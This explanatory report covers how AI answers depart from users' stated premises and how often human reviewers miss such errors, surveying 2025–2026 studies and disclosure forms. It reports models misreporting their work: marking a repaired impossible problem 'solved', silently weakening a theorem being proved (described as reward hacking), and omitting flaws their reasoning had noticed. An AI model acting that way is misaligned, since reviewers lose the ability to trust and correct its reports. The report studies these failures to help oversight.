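# Making AI Answers Show Their Premises So That Human Reviewers Can Catch Errors

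## What does it mean for an AI answer to depart from the user's premises?

People who ask a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) a question usually include some facts, definitions or conditions, such as a sum of money or a definition from a contract. These are the stated premises. An off-premise answer rests on something else because the model contradicted, dropped, redefined or added to what the user wrote. Such an answer can be wrong even if every step of the reasoning is sound, so a person who checks only the steps will miss the error. Premise disclosure refers to three ways of showing a reader what an answer rests on. The reviewer is whoever decides whether to accept the answer, who may be the user, an expert or a paid rater.

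### One wrong answer in four forms

Suppose a user asks how much interest 10,000 earns at 5% simple interest over three years. Simple interest accrues only on the original sum, so the answer is 10,000 × 0.05 × 3 = 1,500. But the model compounds the interest, adding each year's interest to the balance before calculating the next year's, and gets 10,000 × (1.05³ − 1) = 1,576.25. The arithmetic is correct, but it answers a question about compound interest. This wrong answer can reach the reviewer with no disclosure or with one of the three kinds of disclosure.

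| Form | What the reviewer reads | What could reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | "The interest is 1,576.25." | A fresh calculation |
| Restatement | "You have 10,000 at 5% a year, compounded annually, for three years. The interest is 1,576.25." | The words "compounded annually", set against the user's "simple" |
| Assumption list | "The interest is 1,576.25. Assumptions: no withdrawals; interest joins the balance each year; no tax." | The middle item, if the reviewer knows that simple interest never joins the balance |
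| Deviation flag | "The interest is 1,576.25. Note: you specified simple interest, but this figure uses annual compounding." | The note |

A restatement repeats the user's facts as the model understood them. An assumption list sets out what the model took as given beyond the user's words. A deviation flag marks where the answer departs from a stated premise or where a premise cannot hold. A flag leaves the reviewer the least work, but the model can only raise one if it has detected the departure. A restatement doesn't require this, but it must match the calculation. If a model copies out "5% simple interest" and then compounds the interest anyway, the restatement falsely reassures the reviewer.

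### Five kinds of departure

Published examples sort fairly well into five kinds.

- Contradicting a stated fact. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, gave models a puzzle about "permanently infertile" rabbits, and a model made them temporarily infertile, which turned the puzzle back into the famous one about Fibonacci numbers.
- Dropping a condition. In a problem from the same collection z is a positive real number, and the models solved it as if z were a complex number.
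- Reverting to a word's usual meaning. Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Ignore Definitions*, told models that AB stands for A + B (in logic, "A or B"), and two of the three went on reading AB as "A and B".
- Adding an unstated fact. Asked by the same team for "A and B" where A is ½, a value that ordinary two-valued logic does not allow, one model picked fuzzy logic, in which truth comes in degrees, and answered ½.
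- Repairing an impossible premise. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, described a beam whose left end must lift, together with a gauge reading that has it sinking; one model set the reading aside, solved the corrected problem and reported the original as "solved".

The prompt that redefined AB as A + B ("A or B") asked for a simplification of AB + A′B, where A′ means "not A". ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro answered B, which is correct under the textbook rules. Under the prompt's definition, the expression becomes A + B + A′ + B, which is always true because either A or not-A always holds. A reviewer who knows Boolean algebra but has forgotten the definition at the top of the page would readily accept B.

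Thota and colleagues have a similar scheme to these five. Their error types include semantic override (reverting to the usual meaning), assumption injection, constraint dropping and task misread (answering a different question from the one asked). Their prompts include impossible premises, but their scheme has no error type for them.

The kinds of departure are not sharply separated. In the interest example, the model may have read "simple" and overridden it, skipped the word, or defaulted to what "interest" usually means at a bank. All three lead to 1,576.25, so the number alone cannot show which happened, but here it will count as contradicting a stated fact. Jang and colleagues tried to separate overriding from misunderstanding. An AI judge read the first 15 paragraphs of a model's reasoning and decided whether the model had understood the unusual condition, and the score then counted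 correct answers only among the replies that passed. A low score on this measure means that the model understood the condition but did not follow it. This distinction is useful to whoever trains the model, but perhaps less so to a reviewer, who has the same wrong answer either way.

A model can override a definition only if it was given that definition. Contracts and manuals routinely define a term on one page and use it on another, and users may paste in only the second page. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) describes tests of this situation with invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. On these questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash was right 70% of the time without the source definition and 97% with it, so most of its errors there came from missing information rather than from overriding a definition it had. In this report's terms, a model that supplies the everyday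 meaning of a word whose definition it never saw has added an unstated fact.

Adding is also the kind of departure that most needs a threshold for disclosure, since every answer adds some assumption. The figure of 1,500 assumes that nobody withdraws money halfway through and that the 5% is an annual rate, but readers don't want every such assumption spelled out. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a workable test by calling a problem underspecified when the given facts allow more than one value of the answer. Without the word "simple", the user's request would be underspecified, because the answer could be 1,500, 1,576.25 or 1,614.72, depending on whether the interest compounds and how often. The user would want to know which of these the model had assumed, but an assumption with no plausible alternative can go unstated.

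### Fidelity, critique and ordinary error

Premise fidelity is the degree to which an answer rests on the stated premises and on nothing that contradicts them. Checking the reasoning does not measure it. A clear example comes from mathematics, where a machine can do the checking. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, had the model Claude Opus 4.6 prove that one stage of a compiler preserves the behaviour of programs, using Rocq, a system that verifies proofs mechanically. For programs that never finish, the usual technique compares how many steps a program takes before and after translation. It failed because the translated program can take fewer steps than the original (two instead of three in one small case). Without reporting the difficulty, the model deleted the bound on the number of steps from the statement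 it was supposed to prove and put in a zero where the proof still needed a number. The change came to light only during the proof of the top-level theorem. Paraskevopoulou points out that the machine's guarantee covers the statement actually proved, so it may be worth nothing if the model has weakened that statement.

An, Ye and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in research-level mathematics, as they report in *QED*. Their models would change a quantifier, strengthen an assumption or prove a special case, and present the result as the original theorem. To catch this, they had a separate verifier compare the statement proved with the original problem word by word. This verifier checks only whether the statements match, and the logic of the proof is checked separately.

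Departing from the user's premises is different from making an ordinary factual error. Researchers who study hallucination, meaning plausible output that is false or unsupported, commonly distinguish factuality, which is agreement with the world, from faithfulness, which is agreement with the input. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction, but its definition of faithfulness is broader than premise fidelity because it also covers contradictions within the output and format failures, such as exceeding a word limit. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives an example of a plain factual error, in which a user asks how the EU works and the reply gives the wrong number of countries using the euro. The reply doesn't depart from the user's premises, because the user stated none.

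An answer can follow the user's premises and still be wrong, or depart from them and be right. If the user's account actually compounds annually and the user has mistakenly called the interest simple, then 1,500 is faithful to the request but wrong about the account, while 1,576.25 departs from the user's premise but matches what the bank will pay. A model with access to the account terms might be right to prefer the larger figure, but it should still tell the user that it assumed compound interest.

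That word would be premise critique, which is noticing and saying that a stated premise is false, contradictory or impossible. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, define it formally. A request consists of a set of premises P and a question Q, and it is flawed if P contains an inaccuracy or an inconsistency. A model shows critique ability on a flawed request if its output contains at least one passage that identifies a flaw and explains it:

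Components(output) ∩ ValidCritiques(request) ≠ ∅

This definition doesn't require the model to refuse or to reach a particular number. One of their examples describes a library of 50 books, half of them in English, 10% in German and the rest in Spanish, but a later sentence says 20% are in German. One reply calculates that there are 20 Spanish books and never mentions the contradiction. Another points it out, uses the later figure and answers 15. Only the second reply shows critique, but both had to discard something the user said because no answer can follow premises that contradict each other.

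When a premise is false but consistent with the rest of the problem, a model can be faithful to it without being critical of it. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) found that reasoning models left 26–42% of false presuppositions unchallenged, which is a failure of critique but not of fidelity. In the beam example, the model succeeded at critique but failed at fidelity. The reply that Yang and Wang quote states that the gauge reading is inconsistent with the rest of the problem, then solves a problem the user did not set. It also fills in the status field with "solved", so a program that reads only that field would not detect that anything was wrong.

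### When saying nothing is cooperative

People don't question every premise or announce every assumption in ordinary conversation, and a model need not either. The philosopher Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, compared conversation with baseball. A batter who walks to first base after three balls has broken the rules, and his walking does not turn the three balls into four. But if someone in a conversation says something that makes sense only under some assumption, the parties immediately take that assumption for granted, "provided that nobody objects". Lewis called this accommodation and noted that it holds only within certain limits.

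In *What is Presupposition Accommodation, Again?*, the linguist von Fintel (2006) gives the example of a latecomer who apologises and says they had to take their daughter to the doctor. Listeners may not have known about the daughter, but they accept that she exists, and it would be odd to stop and establish it. According to von Fintel, this works well when listeners have no view of their own and trust the speaker to know, or when the point does not matter to them and they would rather keep the conversation moving. Controversial claims do not meet these conditions and should be stated openly.

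When a user writes "5% simple interest", the model should calculate the interest on those terms without asking whether any bank still offers them, because the user presumably has information about the loan that the model lacks. Models do accept premises in this way. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, took school word problems and added to each question a fact that the problem did not support. When the question was "Given that Jones was born in Ohio, what is the total in dollars?", the model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When the added fact was "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", it multiplied 3 by 14 and answered 42, without mentioning where the price came from. Across four models, objections were 8 to 30 percentage points less frequent when the added fact could be used to calculate an answer. Madiraju does not call this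 a malfunction, since nobody had told the models to reject such facts and it is legitimate to reason from what the asker stipulates. Accepting a premise this way becomes risky when it comes from a search result, a tool or another AI system, because none of these has the user's authority to set the terms of the question.

What the hearer knows also matters. In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) imagine Peter asking Mary, who knows that France has no king, how old the king of France is. If she answers "65" to keep things pleasant, Peter will come away thinking that she believes in the king too. A hearer who doesn't know whether a premise is true may usually let it pass, but that allowance doesn't cover Mary because she knows the premise is false.

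The same reasoning counts against answering 1,576.25 without explanation. That figure is correct only if the interest compounds, so a user who accepts it has accommodated the model's assumption. Neither of von Fintel's circumstances applies. The user is not agnostic, having said that the interest is simple, and the point is relevant because it changes the answer. The user also had no chance to object, because the reply didn't mention compounding. Accepting a user's assumptions without comment is usually cooperative, but expecting the user to accept the model's unstated assumptions is not.

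### The arithmetic of review

How much harm off-premise answers do depends on how many get past the reviewer:

escaped errors = answers × departure rate × miss rate

The departure rate is the share of answers that are off-premise, and the miss rate is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer accepts. If 5% of 1,000 answers are off-premise and the reviewer misses 60% of those, then 50 answers are wrong and the reviewer accepts 30 of them. Halving the miss rate would reduce that to 15. These numbers are illustrative, and measured rates vary. The calculation also treats the two rates as independent, which they may not be, because a reviewer who almost never meets an error might well stop looking for one.

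Disclosure is meant to lower the last factor, the miss rate, by making the 50 wrong answers easier to spot, not by reducing their number. Experiments such as those by Thota and colleagues and by Yang and Wang questioned models without a human reviewer deciding which answers to accept, so they provide direct evidence that departures happen but don't measure how often reviewers miss them.

Restatements and assumption lists take time to read. Suppose, again only for illustration, that either one adds 20 seconds to each answer. Over 1,000 answers, that is about five and a half hours to catch 15 more errors, or roughly 22 minutes per error. If only 0.5% of the answers were off-premise, the same time would catch one or two errors, at nearly four hours each. A deviation flag takes less reading time because it lengthens only the answers that carry it, as long as false alarms (warnings where nothing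 was wrong) stay rare. Four hours is too long to spend catching an interest figure that is off by 76.25, but an engineer who has to approve a beam might find it worthwhile.

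## How often do AI models depart from stated premises without saying so?

Nobody has measured how often AI models depart from stated premises without saying so in ordinary use. On requests built or selected to test for this, researchers have found rates from under 10% to over 90% of answers, depending on the kind of departure and what they counted. These rates are direct evidence of how often models depart from premises, but not of how often reviewers miss the departures.

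### Assumptions behind a data analysis

*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) covers the newest models tested so far. Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code predicting which children reported to a child-protection hotline would be reported again. Hotline workers would use the predictions to decide which calls to investigate. Some of the children in the past records received an investigation and family services, which made a second report less likely. Code that learns from all the records will rate similar children as low-risk, even though the earlier children's risk was low only because of the intervention.

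The workers need to know the risk to a child if nobody steps in. Let X be the child's recorded features, T whether the agency investigated (1 or 0), Y the recorded outcome and Y(0) the outcome without an investigation. The workers need E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without an investigation for a child with those features, but the carelessly written code estimates E[Y | X]. One remedy is to train only on children the agency did not investigate, which gives E[Y | X, T = 0]. Zhang and Coston built parallel tasks about healthcare costs and earnings after job training.

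The basic request described the data and the purpose but gave no hint of the trap. Six models tested in August 2026 never avoided it in their child-welfare or healthcare responses, and avoided it in 20% of their employment responses. Five newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, did better in September, but their results varied widely. Each column below covers 150 responses from these five models. The last row was calculated by subtraction from the published counts.

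| Newer models, no hint | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code avoids the trap | 34 | 3 | 117 |
| The code falls into it, but the prose mentions the problem | 86 | 60 | 21 |
| The code falls into it and the prose is silent | 30 | 87 | 12 |

The employment data are famous among researchers who study cause and effect, and Zhang and Coston suspect that the models' training data included that literature.

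The middle row shows the mismatch the paper emphasises: in 57% of child-welfare responses, the prose acknowledged a problem that the code left unsolved. Most of these responses disclosed the gap, with 63 of the 86 warning explicitly that their code did not estimate outcomes without intervention. All 21 of the employment cases carried the same warning, which is close to what a deviation flag should do. In healthcare, only 25 of the 60 did so, and the other 35 raised the issue without telling the reader that the code suffered from it.

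Among the older models, 8.1% of responses to prompts that explained the setting also made a misleading claim, nearly always that the code estimated the intended outcome when it did not. Without that explanation, the figure was 3.8%. The newer models rarely made such claims (2 of 1,350 responses with the explanation, 5 of 450 without). They also wrote suitable code in 1,345 of those 1,350 responses, compared with roughly half to four-fifths for the older models, depending on the prompt and the task. The newer models therefore nearly always respected the user's explanation of how past decisions affect outcomes, but had trouble with what the user left out.

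Even the correct code rests on assumptions. Training on uninvestigated children works only if, among children with similar records, the decision to investigate did not depend on their underlying risk. Statisticians call this conditional ignorability, and it fails if a hotline worker heard something alarming on the phone that never reached the database. Zhang and Coston found that, among responses with correct code, 2.4% of those from the older models (13 of 534) and 21.1% of those from the newer ones (95 of 450) named at least one assumption of this kind.

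Those two figures come from a single type of prompt, which told the model to train on the uninvestigated cases. When the user dictates a method, a model might reasonably leave its assumptions to the user. But the scoring was lenient, because a response only had to name one assumption, even where the method needs several, and did not have to discuss whether it held. Claude Opus 5.5 named an assumption in 29 of its 30 child-welfare responses, more than the other four newer models combined (25 of 120). So at least one current model does this almost by default, and the low averages probably reflect how developers train their models more than any limit on what models can do.

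### Questions with more than one reading

Everyday questions often leave something out too. "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions sampled from a standard collection, 575 of which human annotators had marked as ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models said yes for 55–80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked only to answer the same questions, no model requested clarification more than 4.9% of the time, and most did so less than 1% of the time. GPT-4o had the widest gap, at 80% against 0.5%.

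Su and Cardie interpret this as evidence that models detect ambiguity without mentioning it. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because GPT-4o also called 62% of the clear questions ambiguous, only 18 percentage points below its rate for the ambiguous ones. A model that calls most questions ambiguous when asked may not be detecting much that it fails to mention.

The behavioural measure is also limited because it recorded only clarifying questions and refusals. The reply "In the 1982 film it was Aileen Quinn" would count as a plain answer even though it tells the reader which film the model assumed. The experiment therefore shows that these models almost never asked, but not how often they stated their reading in passing. The models are also old for a 2026 paper. The OpenAI models range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, and the Claude versions are uncertain (3.5 in the main text, 4.5 in an appendix).

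### Flaws that models notice and leave out

*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) gives better evidence that models notice more than they report, because nobody asked the models whether anything was wrong. It contains 4,623 requests for recommendations of films, news, local businesses, sports goods and books, each with one planted flaw. The model was given the user's history and some data about the items, and was supposed to rely on nothing else. One request was for a book with a font larger than 12 points, but the data had no field for font size. A model that recommended a book anyway would have had to invent its font size.

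Eleven models flagged 51.5% of the flaws on average. Two Llama models from 2024 lowered the average; the other nine, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each flagged between 54% and 60%. Among those nine, the rate varied much more by kind of flaw than by model.

| Planted flaw | Average share flagged |
|---|---|
| The request depends on information the data cannot supply | 76.8% |
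| It asks for something the system cannot or should not do | 67.2% |
| It contradicts itself or the data | 62.9% |
| It leaves out something needed to choose | 10.0% |

The bottom row fits what Su and Cardie found, though the standard may be a little strict. In one request, a user choosing between two weight benches wants one that will hold "my weight and the plates I'm using" but gives no number. One bench has a documented limit of 600 pounds and the other has no listed limit. A shop assistant would probably recommend the first, and few customers would object. Some of the 90% that went unflagged must be similarly harmless.

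On 400 matched requests without a flaw, the models raised a false alarm 0.55% of the time, so excessive warnings do not explain why they failed to mention real flaws. Seven of the models exposed their reasoning, the text a model writes before its answer. When that reasoning identified the flaw, the final answer omitted it 26.9% of the time, and 73.2% of the time for requests with something missing. GPT-5.5 had the lowest overall omission rate, at 19.9%.

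Li and colleagues had described the same behaviour in mathematics in 2025. In one of their problems, Mariah uses a quarter of a skein of yarn and her grandmother uses half. A skein is 364 yards, but a planted sentence says that Mariah used 182 yards, which is half a skein. The model DeepSeek-R1 went back and forth over the contradiction for many paragraphs in its reasoning, then settled on 182. It told the user that the two had used 364 yards in total and did not mention the quarter skein, which would have given a total of 273 yards.

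Li and colleagues found that 15 models criticized a flawed premise unprompted in 4.0% to 40.5% of cases, depending on the model. When told to check the premises for errors, the models did so in 53.5% to 77.9% of cases. OpenAI's o4-mini was the most extreme case, rising from 4.0% to 74.2%, so it was able to detect most of the flaws it had not mentioned. The models caught direct contradictions most often and had the most trouble with mistakes buried in half-finished solutions they had to complete. Difficulty also mattered, with DeepSeek-V3, the best model overall, falling from about 48% on school problems to 29% on olympiad-style ones.

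### Invented facts that a model can use

Models are more likely to accept an unsupported fact if it is useful. Madiraju, whose school word problems the previous section introduced, tested this with a 2×2 design. The added fact was either usable, such as a price ("Given that Wendi sells each of them for $3"), or inert, such as a birthplace. It concerned either a person in the problem or a stranger. The problem supported none of these facts. Varying the person controls for the possibility that models accept any fact about someone already mentioned. Each of the four combinations had 150 items, and every model was tested on all of them.

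| Share of replies flagging the problem | Person in the problem: inert fact | Person in the problem: usable fact | Stranger: inert fact | Stranger: usable fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85% | 55% | 87% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67% | 47% | 69% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 74% | 91% | 79% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 91% | 79% | 92% | 84% |

The drop of 8 to 30 percentage points appears in every model, whether or not the problem mentioned the person. It is smaller in the larger model of each family but remains at 26 billion parameters, which is still small compared with the leading commercial models. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the scoring relied on matching phrases such as "cannot be determined", and a hand check of only 40 replies found an error in the scoring rules.

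Madiraju accepts the use of the invented fact as legitimate conditional reasoning, as with the $3 price for Jones in the previous section, so the unflagged replies in the table are not an error rate. They do show that when a model doesn't flag a premise, this is poor evidence that the premise has any support.

Two other observations are harder to excuse as conditional reasoning. On questions about a reading passage, models sometimes wrote "The passage states" before a premise that Madiraju had invented. This is a false restatement, and a reviewer who trusted it would mistake the invented figure for a quotation. There is no count of how often this happened. In another test, the smallest model had to continue a worked solution in which one intermediate number was either missing or wrong. When that number was near the end, the model reached the correct final answer 98% of the time if it was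 missing but 35% of the time if it was wrong, although the problem contained everything needed to check it. Across all positions, the model flagged the wrong number in only 34% of cases.

### Conditions that the user stated clearly

In most of the tests so far, the request was flawed or incomplete, so the model had to handle the problem somehow. Overriding a clear condition is harder to defend, but the 2026 evidence on it is limited. On prompts that redefined a logical operator or gate, Thota and colleagues scored Claude Haiku 4.5 and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro at 85.7% and Gemini 3 Pro at 71.4%. Those percentages correspond to six and five correct answers out of seven, so a single answer changes the score by about 14 points. The paper's tables are also slightly inconsistent, since Gemini's overall score of 80% on 30 prompts implies six errors but the list of failures marks eight.

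The individual cases are more informative than the rates. One prompt stated that a NAND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is how an AND gate behaves. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected this definition and used the standard one. This counts as an override under the benchmark's rules, but the rejection at least gives the user something to dispute. The two models that read AB as "A and B", after the prompt had defined it as "A or B", gave the textbook answer without saying that they had departed from the prompt's definition.

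Another prompt asked what happens to a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit, when its reset input R is 1. Some flip-flops reset on a 1 and others on a 0, and the prompt did not specify which. All three models assumed that 1 means reset, and none of their answers stated this assumption. Because the answers agreed, comparing them would not have revealed it.

Larger numbers come from a 2025 study by Jang and colleagues, who added an unusual condition to each of 84 competition-style mathematics problems and wrote 80 puzzles that look like famous ones but have a simpler solution. The model Qwen3-32B scored 75% on a set of original competition problems and 33% on the altered versions, counting only replies in which, according to an AI judge, the model had understood the question. Part of the drop may be because the model remembers answers to the original problems, which are public. Some of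 the wrong answers are also presumably ordinary mistakes rather than departures from the premises.

Jang and colleagues emphasize the comparison between models with and without long reasoning. Memory is a less likely explanation for the differences here because both versions faced the same altered problems. Qwen3-235B scored 46% on the altered competition problems with its reasoning mode off and 24% with it on. On the puzzles, its score fell from 74% to 38%. Most of the other pairs showed smaller drops. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changed on the mathematics (58% and 57%) but fell from 80% to 66% on the puzzles, and o3-mini beat the non-reasoning ChatGPT-4o on one set of problems. From the reasoning text, Jang and colleagues identified three patterns behind the failures: generating many alternative interpretations, attending to only part of the instructions, and treating instructions as possible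 typing errors. For example, one prompt stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, and a model's reasoning dismissed this as a typo. Adding a hint to the prompt to counter these patterns raised Qwen3-32B's score from 33% to 45% at best.

All these models date from early 2025 or before. The September 2026 models in Zhang and Coston scored nearly perfectly once a prompt had explained the setting, which suggests that current models may respect stated conditions better, but those conditions did not conflict with a famous puzzle. It is hard to say how much of this behavior remains without testing current models on the altered problems.

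There is no figure for how often models depart from stated premises in mathematical proofs. An and colleagues list changing the theorem among seven common failures of the models they used, and regard it as a form of reward hacking, in which a model produces something that will pass the check instead of doing the task. In one configuration, their system wrote 214 candidate proofs and its verifier accepted 17, all of which human experts also accepted. The paper does not break down the 197 rejections by cause, so altered theorems could account for many of them or very few.

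### Why the rates cannot be averaged

The next table keeps these results separate instead of combining them into one figure. It gives each result as a failure rate, with the range across models or tasks, and shows what the rate is a share of.

| Source | Models | What counts | Share of what | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Coston, November 2026 | Five from September 2026 | Code falls into the trap and prose is silent | All responses without a hint | 8–58% |
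| Madiraju, October 2026 | Four small open models | No flag | Problems with a usable invented fact | 16–53% |
| Chen and colleagues, September 2026 | Eleven, up to GPT-5.5 | No flag | Requests with a planted flaw | 40–81% |
| Su and Cardie, May 2026 | Ten, mostly 2025 or older | No clarifying question | Ambiguous questions | 95–99.8% |
| Thota and colleagues, February 2026 | Three | Wrong answer | Seven redefined operators and gates | 14–29% |
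| Jang and colleagues, May 2025 | Twelve, four of them tested with reasoning on and off | Wrong answer | Altered competition problems, where the model understood the condition | 41–76% |
| Li and colleagues, May 2025 | Fifteen | No unprompted criticism | Mathematics problems with a planted flaw | 60–96% |

A wrong answer to an altered problem, a missing clarifying question and an unflagged price are different events, and only some of them would harm a user. Several of the rates also don't measure whether the model disclosed its departure from the stated premises. Thota and colleagues and Jang and colleagues scored whether the answer was right, so a model could fail even if it disclosed the departure.

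Even within one benchmark, the average depends on the mix of items. Chen and colleagues made 28% of their requests underspecified. With no change in the models' behavior, the average flagging rate would have been about 68% if they had left those requests out, and about 39% if half the requests had been underspecified.

### Planted flaws and everyday requests

In most of these tests, researchers put a flaw or an unusual condition in every item, but real requests are mostly sound. If 2% of the requests to a recommendation service contained a flaw, and models missed 48.5% of those flaws, the average in Chen and colleagues, then about one request in a hundred would get an answer that passes over a flaw. Chen and colleagues describe their benchmark as a diagnostic tool and say it does not estimate how common such failures are. The choice of items also tends to raise the measured failure rates.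 Thota and colleagues call their prompts traps, and Jang and colleagues based their puzzles on earlier work about easy questions that models get wrong.

On the other hand, real flaws may be harder to catch than planted ones, which are usually a single clear sentence in a short prompt. A real flaw may be on page 12 of a contract. Real requests also often contain many irrelevant details, which evidently make flaws harder to catch. When Chen and colleagues removed such details from 400 of their requests, the combined score for finding, locating and handling the flaw rose from 0.53 to 0.67.

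The larger exception is missing information, which is common even in requests that researchers haven't altered. More than half of the questions that Su and Cardie sampled were ambiguous. If half of everyday requests leave something open and models mention it a tenth of the time, as they did with the incomplete recommendation requests, then 45% of all answers would contain an unannounced choice between readings. This is only a rough illustration, and most of those choices would probably be right, because a model tends to pick the usual reading and users usually mean it. None of these studies shows how many would be wrong, which is what a reviewer would most like to know.

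## How often do human reviewers miss wrong AI answers?

Reviewers often miss wrong AI answers, even when they are professionals and the error is easy to see. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?* (2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos showed teachers plainly wrong grades, and the teachers’ own grades still contained roughly half of the error on average. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (2026) that expert analysts chose their AI agent’s favored option 86% of the time, although a coin flip had decided which option the agent would favor.

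Most of the evidence on how often reviewers miss wrong AI answers comes from related tasks, such as grading, copying figures and answering quiz questions. The analysts' situation is the closest to that of a reviewer checking an answer that rests on a wrong premise, because they had to deal with assumptions that an AI brought to their task.

### Why accuracy can hide misses

People who use AI systems usually know that the answers are mostly right but sometimes wrong. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) recreated this situation in two studies. The first gave 192 online participants two-option questions that are hard without specialist knowledge. They could discuss each question with a 2023 version of GPT-4, which they knew was right most of the time but not always. It answered 75% of such questions correctly.

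A participant who accepted every answer from this model would score about 75% and miss every error. Suppose a more careful reviewer sees 100 answers, 75 right and 25 wrong, and rejects 12 of the wrong ones and 15 of the right ones (the rejection numbers are invented). This reviewer misses only 52% of the errors but scores 72%, because rejecting a right answer to a two-option question means choosing the wrong one. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how many errors reviewers miss, and a method that helps them catch more errors can still lower their scores if it leads them to reject too many right answers.

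Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This had no overall advantage but improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. Those questions were only about a quarter of the total, so the gain may have been too small to change the overall result, or extra doubt about the right answers may have canceled it out.

In the second study, participants read long answers from the same model and looked for evidence online. One group also had the model's guidance on how to research its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues relate this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. A person who starts from the model's answer will probably search for that answer, and may well find a page that seems to agree. Time spent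 checking therefore doesn't prove that reviewers miss fewer wrong answers.

Some earlier results were more encouraging. Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people conversing with a model beat both people alone and the model alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed those data, they found that participants were less likely to answer factual questions correctly if the conversation went beyond one turn. This may just be because harder questions led to longer conversations. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. This strategy works as long as people know things that the model does not, which is becoming less common.

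### Teachers who could count the right answers

Goulas and colleagues made the error much easier to find. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student's five answers, a list marking each answer as correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and the rest saw work with one, which deserved a 2. The proposed grade was always wrong by three points, and teachers only had to count the correct answers to see this. Some read that a colleague had proposed the grade, and others that an AI had. They then entered the grade they thought the work deserved.

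When the proposed grade was too harsh, the teachers' own grades were off by an average of 1.6 points if it was labeled as an AI's and 1.4 if it was labeled as a colleague's. When it was too lenient, they were off by 1.8 and 1.9 points. The study does not report miss rates, but these averages limit how high they could be. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged was off by three points, so an average of 1.6 means that at most 53% of teachers left the harsh AI grade unchanged. The limit for the lenient AI grade is about 60%. The actual shares were probably lower, since some teachers will have corrected the grade only partly.

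The AI label increased the remaining error by 22% in the harsh case and made no significant difference in the lenient case. A lot of error also remained under the colleague label, so these teachers would have missed most of the same errors in a colleague's work.

Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the label's effect to a belief that the AI was competent. This is hard to reconcile with their data, in which teachers rated the AI's ability below the human colleague's in both cases. The teachers also gave these ratings after grading, so they may have adjusted the ratings to fit the grade, and Goulas and colleagues treat this part as only suggestive. Not every point of difference was a mistake, either. Several teachers commented that they take illness, learning difficulties or a student's home life into account, which could explain some of the generosity toward the weaker work.

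### Copied figures and planted misinformation

Two other experiments are more useful for explaining why reviewers miss errors than for measuring how often they do. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people in the United States review carbon dioxide figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers actually controlled the AI's suggestions. They varied whether the first three of ten suggestions were right or wrong, whether participants had to correct the errors they flagged, and whether good work earned a bonus.

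Participants who had to make the correction were more likely to accept wrong figures. The bonus had no consistent effect. The best predictor of performance was a person's attitude to AI, which Beck and colleagues had measured a week earlier in a seemingly unrelated survey. Skeptics caught errors more reliably than people who favored automation, who accepted too many wrong figures even though the task had one correct answer in a table.

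In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible misinformation in a chatbot's replies. They recorded the mouse and keyboard activity of 77 people, mostly young adults from two universities, who ranked survival items, summarized an article and planned a trip within a time limit. They scored overreliance by how much of the misinformation ended up in the submitted work. Participants who included more misinformation copied and pasted whole sections and kept returning to the chatbot's replies. Some hesitated over a false statement and asked a follow-up question, but still accepted it.

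### Analysts who adopted their agent's choices

Unlike those participants, the analysts in the experiment by Herdağdelen and colleagues had to notice an assumption. All 50 practiced causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what. They used Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code, to evaluate an advisory program at a fictional farming cooperative, and then recommended whether to expand or end it.

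The request left four analytical choices open, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026) lists these options in *AI advice and expert judgment*.

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Yield per hectare |
| Comparison between farms | Adjusted levels | Changes over time |
| Farms covered | All members | Enrolled farms only |
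| Weighting | By production | Each farm equally |

These choices can change the result. If the advisers persuaded farmers to buy more fertilizer, for example, yield per hectare might rise while yield per dollar fell. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favor, and the participants didn't know this. According to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), on the German site KIberblick, the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not to alter the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option.

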